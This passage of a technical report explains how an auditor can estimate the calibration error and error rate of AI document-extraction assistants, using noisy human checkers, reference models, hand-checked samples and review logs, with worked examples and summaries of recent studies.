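Hanada and Futami show that verdicts from a single checker can fit different true calibration errors equally well. In their example, confidence scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the checker accepts a share $0.35 + 0.3s$ of the answers with score $s$. Two explanations fit perfectly:

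| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | True accuracy at score $s$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $0.25 + 0.5s$ | 0.125 |
| 90% | 10% | $0.3125 + 0.375s$ | 0.156 |

A third explanation is that the checker accepts 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. The same verdicts would then fit an accuracy of exactly $s$, which would make the assistant perfectly calibrated. More verdicts from this checker would not help to choose between these explanations.

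Adding a second checker doesn't let the auditor work out how accurate each checker is if the auditor ignores the confidence scores. Suppose half the answers are right, each checker accepts half of them, and the two agree on 62%. One checker could be right 90% of the time and the other 65%, or both could be right about 74% of the time.

### Two checkers and two confidence groups

With two checkers, the auditor can estimate their error rates by splitting the answers into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group and applying the Hui–Walter model. This 1980 model estimates the error rates of diagnostic tests when no one knows which patients are ill, using results from two tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Here the checkers are the tests, and the confidence groups are the populations.

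Each group provides three observable rates, namely how often the first checker accepts, how often the second does, and how often both do. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, which are two acceptance rates for each checker and the true accuracy in each group. For example, an auditor might see:

| | First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence answers | 83% | 85% | 73.7% |
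| Low-confidence answers | 62% | 70% | 51.8% |

The first checker's acceptance rate differs by 21 points between the groups, and the second checker's by 15. Both differences come from the same difference in accuracy, so the ratio $15/21 = 0.714$ measures how well the second checker separates right answers from wrong ones compared with the first.

Both checkers accept the same answer more often than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. The excess is $0.737 - 0.83 \times 0.85 = 0.0315$ in the high-confidence group and $0.518 - 0.62 \times 0.70 = 0.084$ in the low-confidence group. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, the excess divided by 0.714 must equal $(q_1 - a_1)(b_1 - q_1)$ in each group, where $q_1$ is the first checker's acceptance rate. Solving the two equations gives $a_1 = 0.20$ and $b_1 = 0.90$. The high-confidence answers are then $(0.83 - 0.20)/0.70 = 90\%$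 accurate and the low-confidence answers are 60% accurate, which matches the tolerable system.

The method works only if accuracy differs between the groups. If an assistant's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, accuracy is the same in both groups and the equations have no unique solution. The method therefore fails for the assistants an auditor most wants to identify. If the checkers' acceptance rates hardly differ between groups, this may be the reason, or the checkers may be poor. The auditor could try splitting the answers by supplier instead, provided that the checkers' error rates are the same for both suppliers.

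Six equations for six unknowns also leave no spare equations for testing the assumptions. Three confidence groups would provide nine observable rates for seven unknowns, so the auditor could check whether the model fits, though a good fit wouldn't prove that the assumptions hold.

### Three or more checkers

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) can estimate checkers' error rates without confidence scores if at least three checkers can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that each checker makes mistakes independently at fixed rates, so we can infer those rates from the pattern of agreement among the checkers.

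Let $C_{12}$, $C_{13}$ and $C_{23}$ be the covariances between pairs of checkers' verdicts, which measure how far each pair moves together. Let $T$ be the corresponding quantity for all three checkers at once, the average product of their verdicts' deviations from their means. Then

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 4$$

The checkers' reliability cancels out, so the observed ratio depends only on the share of right answers, $p$. A ratio of 0.76 means that either 70% or 30% of the answers are right. The auditor chooses between the two values by assuming that one particular checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Once $p$ is known, the auditor can use the covariances to work out how often each checker accepts right and wrong answers.

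Software usually fits the model by expectation–maximisation. This method starts with a guess at each checker's error rates, calculates how likely each answer is to be right, uses those probabilities to update the rates, and repeats. It can settle on a poor solution, so Hanada and Futami run it from several starting points in their main experiments.

### Three sources of error and three sets of experiments

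Hanada and Futami's bound on the error in the final estimate has three parts. The first comes from grouping scores into bands, which can hide gaps that cancel out within a band. The second is random error from the finite sample of answers, and it grows as the checkers get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The third comes from mistakes in the estimated acceptance rates, which cause errors in the corrected labels.

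The bound is too loose to be very useful in practice. With 1,000 answers, ten bands and the lenient checkers from the opening example, the sampling part alone allows an error of 0.73 at 95% confidence, and ECE can't exceed 1. The auditor also can't calculate the third part, because it depends on the true acceptance rates.

Actual errors in the experiments were much smaller. Hanada and Futami simulated three independent checkers that wrongly accepted 8% to 18% of negative cases and wrongly rejected 6% to 16% of positive ones. They estimated the checkers' error rates and ECE from the same 8,000 cases. The ECE estimate was off by about 0.004 on average when the true ECE was 0.083 or 0.090. It was off by 0.013 when the true ECE was 0, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and random variation can only push it above zero. Majority voting did nearly as well in some of these tests, since two good checkers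 with independent errors are seldom wrong on the same case.

A second set of experiments used four real datasets, including one on credit-card defaults, with simulated checkers. The noise-corrected ECE differed from the ECE calculated with the original labels by 0.006 on average with two checkers and 0.004 with four. Adjusting the scores with the checkers' average verdicts worsened calibration, raising mean ECE from 0.080 to 0.101. Mean ECE fell to 0.014 when the adjustment used corrected labels instead.

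The experiment with real human mistakes is the most informative one for an auditor. Three people had labelled each of 50,000 small photographs, and Hanada and Futami reduced the task to distinguishing animals from vehicles. They compared a model's original scores with two adjusted versions:

| Scores | ECE with benchmark labels | ECE with averaged human labels | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
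| Original | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Adjusted to averaged human labels | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Adjusted to corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

An auditor relying on the averaged human labels would have preferred the adjustment that doubled the calibration error and rejected the one that nearly removed it. The noise-corrected ECE ranked the two adjustments correctly, even though nobody had verified that the labelers' mistakes were independent. But none of the experiments involved scanned documents, and reading a faint fax is much harder than telling an animal from a vehicle.

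### What poor scans do to the assumptions

Estimating the error rates this way assumes that, given the true answer, checkers make mistakes independently of one another. Poor scans break this assumption because the same smudge can mislead every checker, as it can mislead several AI models.

Suppose three checkers each accept 80% of the 240 wrong answers at confidence 0.95. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 115 of those answers, and the disagreements can be used to estimate how unreliable the checkers are. But if 192 of the wrong answers come from smudged digits that all three checkers misread, and all three reject the other 48, each checker still accepts 80% of the wrong answers, yet they agree on every answer. A model that estimates reliability from disagreement will then estimate that the checkers are perfect and report an accuracy of 94%.

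Hanada and Futami point out that the correction itself does not require independence. If the auditor has measured the 80% rate another way, such as with reliable labels on a sample of these documents, the formula still gives 70%.

It does require each checker's error rates to be the same at every confidence level. That may not hold if the checkers can see the scores. Suppose they accept 80% of wrong answers marked 0.95 but only 40% of those marked 0.60, because the low score makes them look harder. Over the bad system's 320 wrong answers, the average false-acceptance rate is 70%. An auditor who knows this average and uses it for both groups gets these results:

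| | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers accept | 94% | 76% |
| Corrected accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 60% |

The estimated AUROC is 0.72, but the true value is 0.54. The checkers' reaction to the scores made the scores look much better at finding errors than they are. The estimated ECE matches the true value of 0.20 by coincidence, so ECE alone would not reveal the problem.

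Auditors should hide the assistant's confidence scores from checkers, but this may not be enough. If faint pages lower the assistant's confidence and also cause the checkers to make more mistakes, the checkers' error rates will vary with the score even though they never see it. The auditor could estimate the error rates separately for clear and faint pages, but each group would then have fewer answers, and the checkers may still make the same mistakes as each other within a group.

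The models also assume that the same checkers judge every answer. In an office where staff take turns, "the second checker" may be a different person each day, with different error rates. Finally, the models assume that each answer is definitely right or wrong. If one checker thinks "the total" includes tax and another thinks it doesn't, treating their disagreement as a mistake will distort the estimated error rates for both.

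### Adding a few reliable labels

A small set of reliable labels can anchor these estimates. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines such a set with many more unlabelled cases that several models have scored. Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, its method uses the models' probabilities, not just their yes-or-no decisions, and doesn't assume that the models err independently.

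If three models each give a probability that an invoice answer is right, every answer can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. Right answers tend to lie in one region and wrong answers in another, with some overlap. The method uses all the points to estimate how right and wrong answers are distributed, keeping each labelled answer in the group its label gives. It then uses each unlabelled answer's position to calculate the probability that the answer is right. To estimate ECE or AUROC, it draws labels at random according to these probabilities, calculates the metric, and averages it over many draws.

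Shanmugam and colleagues tested this on hospital records, online comments, molecules and short texts. Each test used 1,000 unlabelled cases and 20, 50 or 100 labelled ones. On the five yes-or-no tasks with 20 labels, the ECE estimates were off by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.038 for the next best method. Matching that accuracy with labels alone would have taken 539 labels on average.

The advantage over using labels alone fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. It was also smaller, at 2.3 times, for text classifiers built on language models. Fitting the method to one model at a time gave worse estimates, so the additional models contributed useful information.

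Nobody seems to have tried this on document assistants, and an auditor would have to adapt it. The tests used models that choose from a fixed list of classes, while an invoice total could be any number. Asking each model how likely the assistant's answer is to be right would turn the task into a yes-or-no question. The auditor would also have to adjust scores of exactly 1.00, because the method converts probabilities to a logarithmic scale on which 1.00 is infinite.

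Shared misreadings remain a risk. When every model confidently accepts the same misread digit, that answer falls among the points for right answers, and only a label can show that it is wrong. If such errors make up 2% of all answers, a random sample of 20 labeled answers has a 67% chance of containing none of them.

The labelled answers must also come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. An operator's review log doesn't meet this condition if staff check only low-confidence answers, because the method would have to extrapolate from errors at, say, 0.60 confidence to errors at 0.95.

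### A reference model that contradicts the assistant

Another approach replaces the checkers with a reference model whose confidence is calibrated, though it may be less accurate than the assistant. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, show that some disagreements between the two models' scores prove that the assistant is miscalibrated.

The simplest contradiction is between averages. Suppose the reference estimates how likely each of the assistant's answers is to be right, and these estimates average 80%. If the reference is calibrated, 80% of the assistant's answers are right. The assistant's own confidence averages 88%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average accuracy and average confidence:

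$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,|\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}| \;\ge\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{acc}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{conf}]\bigr| = |0.80 - 0.88| = 0.08$$

This limit can equal the true ECE. A calibrated reference would average 84% for the tolerable system, giving a limit of 0.04, and 68% for the bad system, giving a limit of 0.20. Both limits match the true ECE because neither system is underconfident at any score.

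An auditor who trusts neither model can still put a lower bound on their combined calibration error. If the reference model's estimates average 80% and the assistant's average 88% on the same answers, their calibration errors must add up to at least 0.08, whatever the true accuracy is. Kong and colleagues relate this to an economics result about betting. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if an answer is right, and each model's estimates are used as prices. A trader could buy tickets at the reference model's average of €0.80 and sell them at the assistant's average of €0.88, making an average of €0.08 per answer no matter which answers are right.

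Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some assignment of right and wrong answers would make both of them calibrated. Two models with the same average confidence can still fail this test if their scores conflict on particular groups of answers. As with Kato's logical checks, passing shows only that no contradiction was found. For example, if a reference model gives every answer 88% and the pair passes, both models could be perfectly calibrated, or the assistant could be right 88% of the time at both of its confidence levels. In the second case, the assistant's scores would be useless for finding errors and its ECE would be 0.112.

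### Adjusting the scores to remove the contradiction

Kong and colleagues mainly aim to improve the assistant's scores, which they do by projection. They first run the assistant and the reference model on unlabelled questions and record how often each pair of scores occurs. They then find every set of accuracies that the assistant's scores could have if the reference were calibrated, and choose the set closest to the original scores. They measure closeness using a distance derived from a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. The operator can then apply the adjustment without running the reference again.

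In the example with averages of 80% and 88%, suppose the reference gives every answer the same 80%. The closest possible scores to the assistant's are then each 0.08 lower, so 0.95 becomes 0.87 and 0.60 becomes 0.52. If the reference is right about the average, this improves the Brier score by $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, whichever answers are wrong. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee and show that some improvement is certain exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

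Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC. A reference that gives the same estimate for every document can therefore show that the assistant is overconfident, but not whether it is less confident when it is wrong. A reference whose estimates vary between documents could provide some evidence about that.

Kong and colleagues tested projection on three families of open-weight text models with 8 billion parameters. In each family, the model to be corrected was the version trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the base version from before that training. The base versions were usually less accurate but better calibrated. The figures below are ECEs on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one on general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and one on common sense (CommonsenseQA):

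| Family and benchmark | Reference | Instruction-tuned model | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, general knowledge | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, common sense | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1, general knowledge | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1, common sense | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3, general knowledge | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3, common sense | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

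Projection lowered ECE by at least 47% in all six cases and hardly changed accuracy. In three of them, it also beat temperature scaling fitted with labels.

A calibrated reference model doesn't always help. Llama's base model had the lowest ECE of the three on both benchmarks, yet the corrected scores were still the worst. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model's large share of low-confidence answers, which provided little information. In the last row of the table, projection worked well even though the reference was far from calibrated, with an ECE of 0.135, but an auditor couldn't count on that happening again.

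### Knowing that the reference is calibrated

The proof of miscalibration depends on how accurate the reference is. In the simplest example, the limit falls from 0.08 to 0.03 if the reference's average could be wrong by five percentage points, and to zero if it could be wrong by eight.

The guarantee for the adjusted scores is even more sensitive, because Kong and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square root of the reference's calibration error. For the 0.08 adjustment, their formula guarantees an improvement only if the reference's ECE is below 0.0016, and their own references all had much higher ECEs. But the formula is very conservative. A direct calculation for this example shows that lowering every score by 0.08 improves the Brier score as long as true accuracy is below 84%, so the reference's average could be up to four points too low and the adjustment would still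 help.

Kong and colleagues recommend choosing a reference model based on prior knowledge of the models or a small labelled set. They based their own choice on prior evidence that base language models tend to be better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. That evidence comes from multiple-choice text questions, so it doesn't show that a base vision-language model has calibrated confidence about smudged digits. The auditor also may not have access to a base version of the operator's model.

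Good calibration on other documents is also weak evidence that a reference model is well calibrated on the documents being audited. The confidence model in *VERDICT* was well calibrated on familiar kinds of documents, but its ECE reached 0.354 on an unfamiliar collection. If a reference model were that miscalibrated, an auditor could not tell from an eight-point disagreement with the assistant which of the two was wrong.

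The reference model also has to predict the same event as the assistant's confidence score. In the experiments, each model reported its confidence in its own answer, and the projection linked the two confidences through the fixed list of options. If a reference model is 80% sure of its own reading of an invoice total, that figure doesn't give the probability that the assistant's different reading is right. The auditor would have to ask the reference model about the assistant's answer, and then establish that it is calibrated on that question.

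An auditor can use the assistant's overall accuracy as the reference instead of a model. If 80% of a random sample of answers are right according to reliable labels, assigning 80% confidence to every answer is calibrated by construction, apart from sampling error. This reference does not distinguish between documents, but it is enough to show that an average confidence of 88% is too high.

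## Checking a small sample by hand

An auditor who can see the pages can usually get reliable labels for a few hundred answers, even when labelling all of them isn't feasible. At three minutes a check, 200 answers take ten hours. That sample is large enough to tell apart the two systems with identical logs in the 1,000-question example, because 200 randomly chosen high-confidence answers would contain about 20 errors for one system and 60 for the other. The calculations below assume that the checks are correct. If checkers make mistakes, the results need the corrections described earlier.

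### An exact interval for the error rate

Suppose the auditor checks 200 of the 800 answers at confidence 0.95, chosen at random, and finds 20 errors. The observed error rate is 10%, but a different 200 would give a slightly different figure. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every error rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For $k$ errors in $n$ checks, its two ends solve

$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid r_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid r_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

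where $X$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent checks when the true error rate is $r$. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly, without a bell-curve approximation, and it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

For 20 errors in 200 checks, the interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%. The scores implied an error rate of 5%. If that rate were correct, 20 or more errors would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor can reject it. With 60 errors, the interval would run from 24% to 37%.

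Often the auditor only wants to know how high the error rate could be. A one-sided 95% limit is enough for this, and it puts the whole 5% chance of missing the true rate at the upper end. If $n$ checks find no errors, the limit is the value of $r$ that solves $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, which is roughly $3/n$. For example, finding no errors in 300 checks gives a limit of 1.0%.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error |
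|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 wrong entries a year for an operator that accepts 100,000 answers.

### From the interval to a limit on selective risk

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers, so checking a random sample of them by hand gives an upper limit on that rate. If 20 of 200 checked answers are wrong, the one-sided upper limit is 14.2%.

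This works if someone fixed the threshold before seeing the labels. If the operator tries twenty thresholds on the same labels and keeps the most favourable, its result may be due to chance. The usual correction, which *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies to claims about images, is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. The operator then takes the lowest threshold whose stricter limit is still below the target. With no errors in 300 checks, correcting for twenty thresholds raises the limit from 1.0% to 2.0%.

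In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin used this method on language models that misquote the Qur'an and hadiths (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds). They collected seven sets of model outputs, scored each quotation by how much the outputs disagreed with the majority, and abstained when disagreement was high. They split the labelled data 60/40 and chose the abstention threshold using a Clopper–Pearson limit adjusted for the number of thresholds. For correcting wrong quotations, abstaining on 44% of them brought accuracy on the rest to 94%.

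For comparison, the best system in the competition that supplied the data scored 68.2% (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025, *IslamicEval 2025*). That score is a weak benchmark, because declaring every wrong quotation uncorrectable would have scored 67.5%. The comparison is also indirect, because the competition used a separate test set whose labels aren't public.

The 94% is an observed accuracy, and the same data support only a looser limit on the error rate. The development set had only 50 annotated answers for this task. At the dataset's average of about two wrong quotations per answer, that is roughly 100 quotations, of which about 60 would go into the larger part of the split and about 34 would pass the threshold. If 2 of those 34 were wrong, the observed error rate would be 6%, but the 95% upper limit would be 17% for a threshold fixed in advance, or 23.5% for a threshold chosen from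 seven candidates, the most that disagreement among seven outputs allows. These counts are a rough reconstruction, but they show why an auditor should ask for the limit as well as the accuracy.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) gives an example closer to document work. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted fields from 800 receipts, and a trained confidence model accepted about a third of the fields, with a target error rate of 10%. Three people then independently checked 149 accepted fields and found 2 errors. That is a rate of 1.3%, with an exact confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%, which is well below the target. Because Claude worked from the receipts' OCR text, the result doesn't cover errors a vision-language model would make in reading the images itself.

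The labels used to certify a score also have to be separate from those used to train it. When Gurram trained a confidence model and set its threshold on the same fields, the error rate among accepted fields averaged 12.7% and exceeded the 10% target in 95% of repeated trials.

### Several fields from one invoice

The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent checks. Fields from one invoice aren't independent, because a faint scan or an unfamiliar layout tends to cause errors in several at once. The design effect measures how much information is lost as a result. A design effect of 2 means that 200 checks are only as informative as 100 independent ones. Gurram estimated the design effect at 1.84 to 2.45 on receipts and forms.

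With a design effect of 2, the 20 errors in 200 checks count as 10 in 100. The interval widens to 4.9–17.6%, so the auditor can no longer rule out the claimed 5%.

Treating answers to the same question as independent can produce a false guarantee. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, had five vision-language models answer the same questions about medical images. For one confidence score, treating the five answers as independent appeared to justify accepting 26.9% of answers at an error tolerance of 20%. Treating each question, rather than each answer, as the independent unit justified accepting only 6.0%. On new questions, 20.9% of the answers accepted using the first calculation's threshold were wrong, just over the tolerance.

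The simplest method is to check one field from each of 200 invoices. If some invoices have many more fields than others, this estimates the average error rate per invoice, not per field. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends the per-document rate because documents with many fields would otherwise dominate the average. It also recommends separately reporting the rate of critical errors among accepted items, which is sensible when a wrong account number does far more harm than a wrong item description.

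Strict targets are hard to certify even with many more labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had about 1,000 labelled questions for one of their datasets. For each of the three most accurate models, they could use the best score to certify about half of the answers at a 20% tolerance, but none at 5%. Thresholds chosen without the statistical limit, because they looked good enough on the labels, broke the 20% tolerance on new questions in 14 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 20 for certified thresholds.

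### Why ECE takes many more checks

Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to estimate than an error rate. Wang, whose impossibility theorem covers auditors without labels, also works out how much labels help. For a system with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $m$ randomly chosen checks, the best achievable worst-case error in estimating ECE scales as

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

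where $L$ is again the fastest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Halving the error of an ordinary error-rate estimate takes four times as many checks. Halving this one takes eight times as many.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing the confidence bands. With $B$ bands of equal width, gaps that cancel within a band can hide an error of up to $L/B$. Narrower bands reduce this error, but each contains fewer checks, so the estimated accuracy in each band is off by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. These random errors don't cancel across bands, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. The two sources of error are equal when $B = (L^2 m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and each is then $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$.

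For a system with a 2% error rate, 500 checks and $L = 1$ give a scale of 0.034, which is larger than the error rate. Reducing the scale to 0.01 would take 20,000 checks. By contrast, finding 10 errors in the same 500 checks would give an exact interval of 1.0% to 3.6% for the error rate.

The figure of 0.034 isn't a margin of error, because it leaves out several constants. Wang's estimates of $L$ for real models range from 1 to 5, and $L = 5$ raises the scale to 0.058. The formula also omits a multiplier, and in the calculation above, the two sources of error together come to 0.068 even with $L = 1$. The proof that no method can do better has a logarithmic factor that Wang could not remove.

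The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it covers scores spread over a continuous range. The log in the 1,000-question example has only two distinct scores, so ECE depends on two accuracy rates, and the auditor can estimate each with an ordinary random sample.

Wang also describes a sharp limit at $m\varepsilon \approx 1$, where $m$ is the number of checks and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Below this limit, miscalibration about as large as the error rate, such as the difference between 2% and 4% errors, is undetectable. At a 2% error rate, the limit is about 50 checks, in which one would expect a single error. With 30 checks, a system with a 2% error rate would show no errors 55% of the time and one with a 4% error rate would show none 29% of the time, so finding no errors does little to distinguish them.

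However, with the value Wang gives for one of the constants, the proof rules out detection only below about two checks at this error rate. The figure of 50 is a sensible rule of thumb that Wang's simulations support, but it doesn't apply to gross failures. If a system claims 98% accuracy but is right 70% of the time, ten checks will nearly always find an error and usually several.

### Choosing the confidence levels to check

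In the example with 500 checks, the best number of bands is about 29, with 17 checks in each. About 70% of those bands would contain no errors, and chance differences between them would count as miscalibration. An auditor who instead checks 100 answers at each of five confidence levels can see whether the gap at each level is real and its direction. Once the direction is clear, chance errors above and below the true gap can cancel out.

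Wang argues that choosing levels adaptively reduces the error to a scale of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which doesn't depend on $L$. For the same 500 checks, this is 0.006 instead of 0.034. In tests on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, ECE estimates from 2,000 labels chosen this way were off by 0.008 to 0.009 for all three models.

One step in the proof is wrong as written because it relies on the gap being near zero only over a narrow range of scores, but in a well-calibrated system the gap is near zero everywhere. The rate may still be right, but an auditor shouldn't treat 0.006 as guaranteed. The method also requires plenty of answers at each chosen level and the assumption that accuracy changes smoothly between levels.

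### Random, banded and disagreement samples

Any method of choosing answers can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate if every answer has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If answer $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of being checked, the estimate is

$$\widehat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{1-y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each error found in the sample is weighted to represent both itself and a share of the unchecked answers. In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of being checked, so the weighted estimate equals the sample's ordinary error rate.

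Suppose the auditor checks 100 answers at each confidence level in the tolerable system and finds 10 errors at 0.95 and 40 at 0.60. The raw error rate in the sample is 25%. But each checked answer at 0.95 represents eight answers in the full set, and each one at 0.60 represents two, so the weighted estimate is $(10 \times 8 + 40 \times 2)/1000 = 16\%$, which matches the system's true error rate.

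*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows how large the error can be without reweighting. The researchers picked equal numbers of images at each score from an AI judge, 168 in total, and four people rated them. One unweighted estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38, on a scale where the raters' averages ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

The best way to divide 200 checks between the two confidence levels depends on what the auditor wants to know. These are the standard errors for the tolerable system, in percentage points:

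| Checks at 0.95 / at 0.60 | Overall error rate | Error rate at 0.95 | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 160 / 40 (simple random sample) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| 142 / 58 (Neyman allocation) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 / 100 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Neyman allocation gives each group a share of the checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. It is the best of the three methods for estimating the overall error rate, and needs about 15% fewer checks than a random sample. Checking the same number from each group is no better than a random sample for that estimate, but it is the best method for testing whether errors are more common at low confidence.

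The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate them with a smaller model. They have it answer each question ten times, group the questions by how much its answers vary, and check relatively more questions from the groups with more variation. On four benchmarks, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. The smallest reduction was on the only benchmark with images, which needed 68 labels instead of 80. None of the benchmarks consisted of business documents.

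Liu and colleagues also tried giving every question its own chance of selection, based on the smaller model's uncertainty, but this did no better than random sampling. When the smaller model is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected and therefore gets a huge weight if it is. A few such questions can dominate the estimate. Misreadings shared by both models would cause the same problem on scans, so sorting questions into a few broad groups is safer.

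A natural way to group the answers is by whether two models disagree. In the earlier example, a second model disagreed with 80 of the 800 high-confidence answers. Suppose the auditor checks all 80 and finds 60 errors, then checks a random 120 of the other 720 and finds 3. The error rate among the 200 checked answers is 31.5%. But the auditor checked only one in six of the 720, so each error found there counts six times, and the estimate for all 800 answers is $(60 + 3 \times 6)/800 = 9.75\%$.

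The only uncertainty comes from the 720 answers on which the models agreed. The exact interval for 3 errors in 120 is 0.5% to 7.1%, or about 4 to 51 errors in that group. The overall error rate is therefore between 8% and 14%, a narrower range than the 6% to 15% from 200 random checks.

The 120 checks are worth doing even though they find few errors, because only they can reveal mistakes both models make. If the second model shared 160 of the bad system's errors, about 27 of the 120 checks would find one, and the auditor would know that agreement between the models was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

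Samples chosen only for disagreement are useful for finding errors but can't give an error rate. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which built a test set for identifying speakers' attributes from text, deliberately included extra cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels. It warns that the test set is harder than the original data, and that Claude's scores need particular caution because Claude helped select the cases. An auditor who used the assistant under test to choose the sample would have the same problem.

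### What review logs leave out

Operators often already have thousands of labels in their review logs, but usually only for answers that scored below the threshold. In the 1,000-question example, staff find 80 errors with the threshold at 0.60, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all the accepted answers are right, to 88%, if they are all wrong. Another year of reviews under the same rule would not narrow this range.

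Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in lending, where a bank sees repayment only for the loans it approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* studies it in hospital records, where the outcome is missing for patients whose doctors never ordered the test. The paper combines the reweighting above with a model that predicts the loss for unlabeled cases.

Two conditions matter most when an auditor uses a review log. First, among answers with the same recorded features, such as the confidence score and the supplier, those that staff reviewed must be as likely to be right as those they didn't. Second, every kind of answer must have had some chance of review.

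If staff also reviewed a random 5% of the high-confidence answers, the log meets both conditions. Suppose this sample contained 40 answers, 4 of them wrong. The raw error rate in the log is $84/240 = 35\%$. Because staff checked 1 in 20 high-confidence answers, each of the 4 errors represents about 20 errors, and the corrected estimate is $(80 + 4 \times 20)/1000 = 16\%$.

If staff reviewed none of the high-confidence answers, $\pi_i$ is zero for those answers and the formula has nothing to reweight. A predictive model can still extrapolate an estimate from the low-confidence answers. In one simulation in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, the combined method stayed unbiased as labels disappeared from one end of the data, probably because the relationship was regular enough to extrapolate. An auditor can't count on this. Both systems in the example are right 60% of the time at 0.60 confidence,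 so any extrapolation from those answers gives the same result for both, even if their accuracy at high confidence differs.

Reviews that seem to fill the gap may break the condition about recorded features. For example, staff might open a high-confidence invoice because the supplier phoned to complain. Errors are much more common among such invoices, so if the log doesn't record the call, reweighting will overstate the error rate. In the study's simulations, every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of a label.

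Random checks of accepted answers solve both problems. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper by bank researchers, describes mandatory sample checks of processed items, including those approved automatically, as a steady source of new labels. An operator that accepts 800 answers a week could send a random 40 of them to staff. After five weeks the auditor would have 200 checks, if the model and the mix of documents stayed the same. Software should pick the answers and mix them into the ordinary review queue with the scores hidden.

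## Evidence from deployed document systems

Most public figures on deployed document systems come from the companies that sell them. These figures cover how well confidence scores rank answers, how much staff time a customer saved, or how often extracted values were right. An auditor mainly wants the error rate among answers that nobody checked, which is the hardest figure to find.

### Microsoft's confidence model and an insurer's review queue

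*From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes how a large insurance company uses Azure Content Understanding, Microsoft's service for extracting fields from documents. A separately trained confidence model, rather than the language model that extracts the values, estimates how reliable each field is. The service also links each value to the place on the page that supports it.

In *Azure Content Understanding* (Baeke, 2026), an independent developer describes trying the service. For a sample invoice, it returned the number 2026-0147 with a confidence of 0.989, a page number and the coordinates of a box around the text. A reviewer can check such a value in seconds. But if the service put the subtotal in the field for the total, the box around it would look just as convincing.

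The July 2025 version of Microsoft's transparency note for the service adds that the service returns no value if it can't link one to text in the document. This should reduce invented values, but the service will still return text that is wrong in the document itself or that people can't see on the page.

Filcik also cites the AUROC gain of up to 14% mentioned earlier, which Microsoft (2026) attributes to internal evaluations. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting AUROC. A 14% relative gain could raise it from 0.85 to 0.97, or from 0.70 to 0.80, where the wrong answer would still get the higher score in a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The gain also doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, and it doesn't extend to every model. In its August guide, Microsoft reported a significant drop in confidence quality with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano and advised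 customers who depend on the scores to avoid both.

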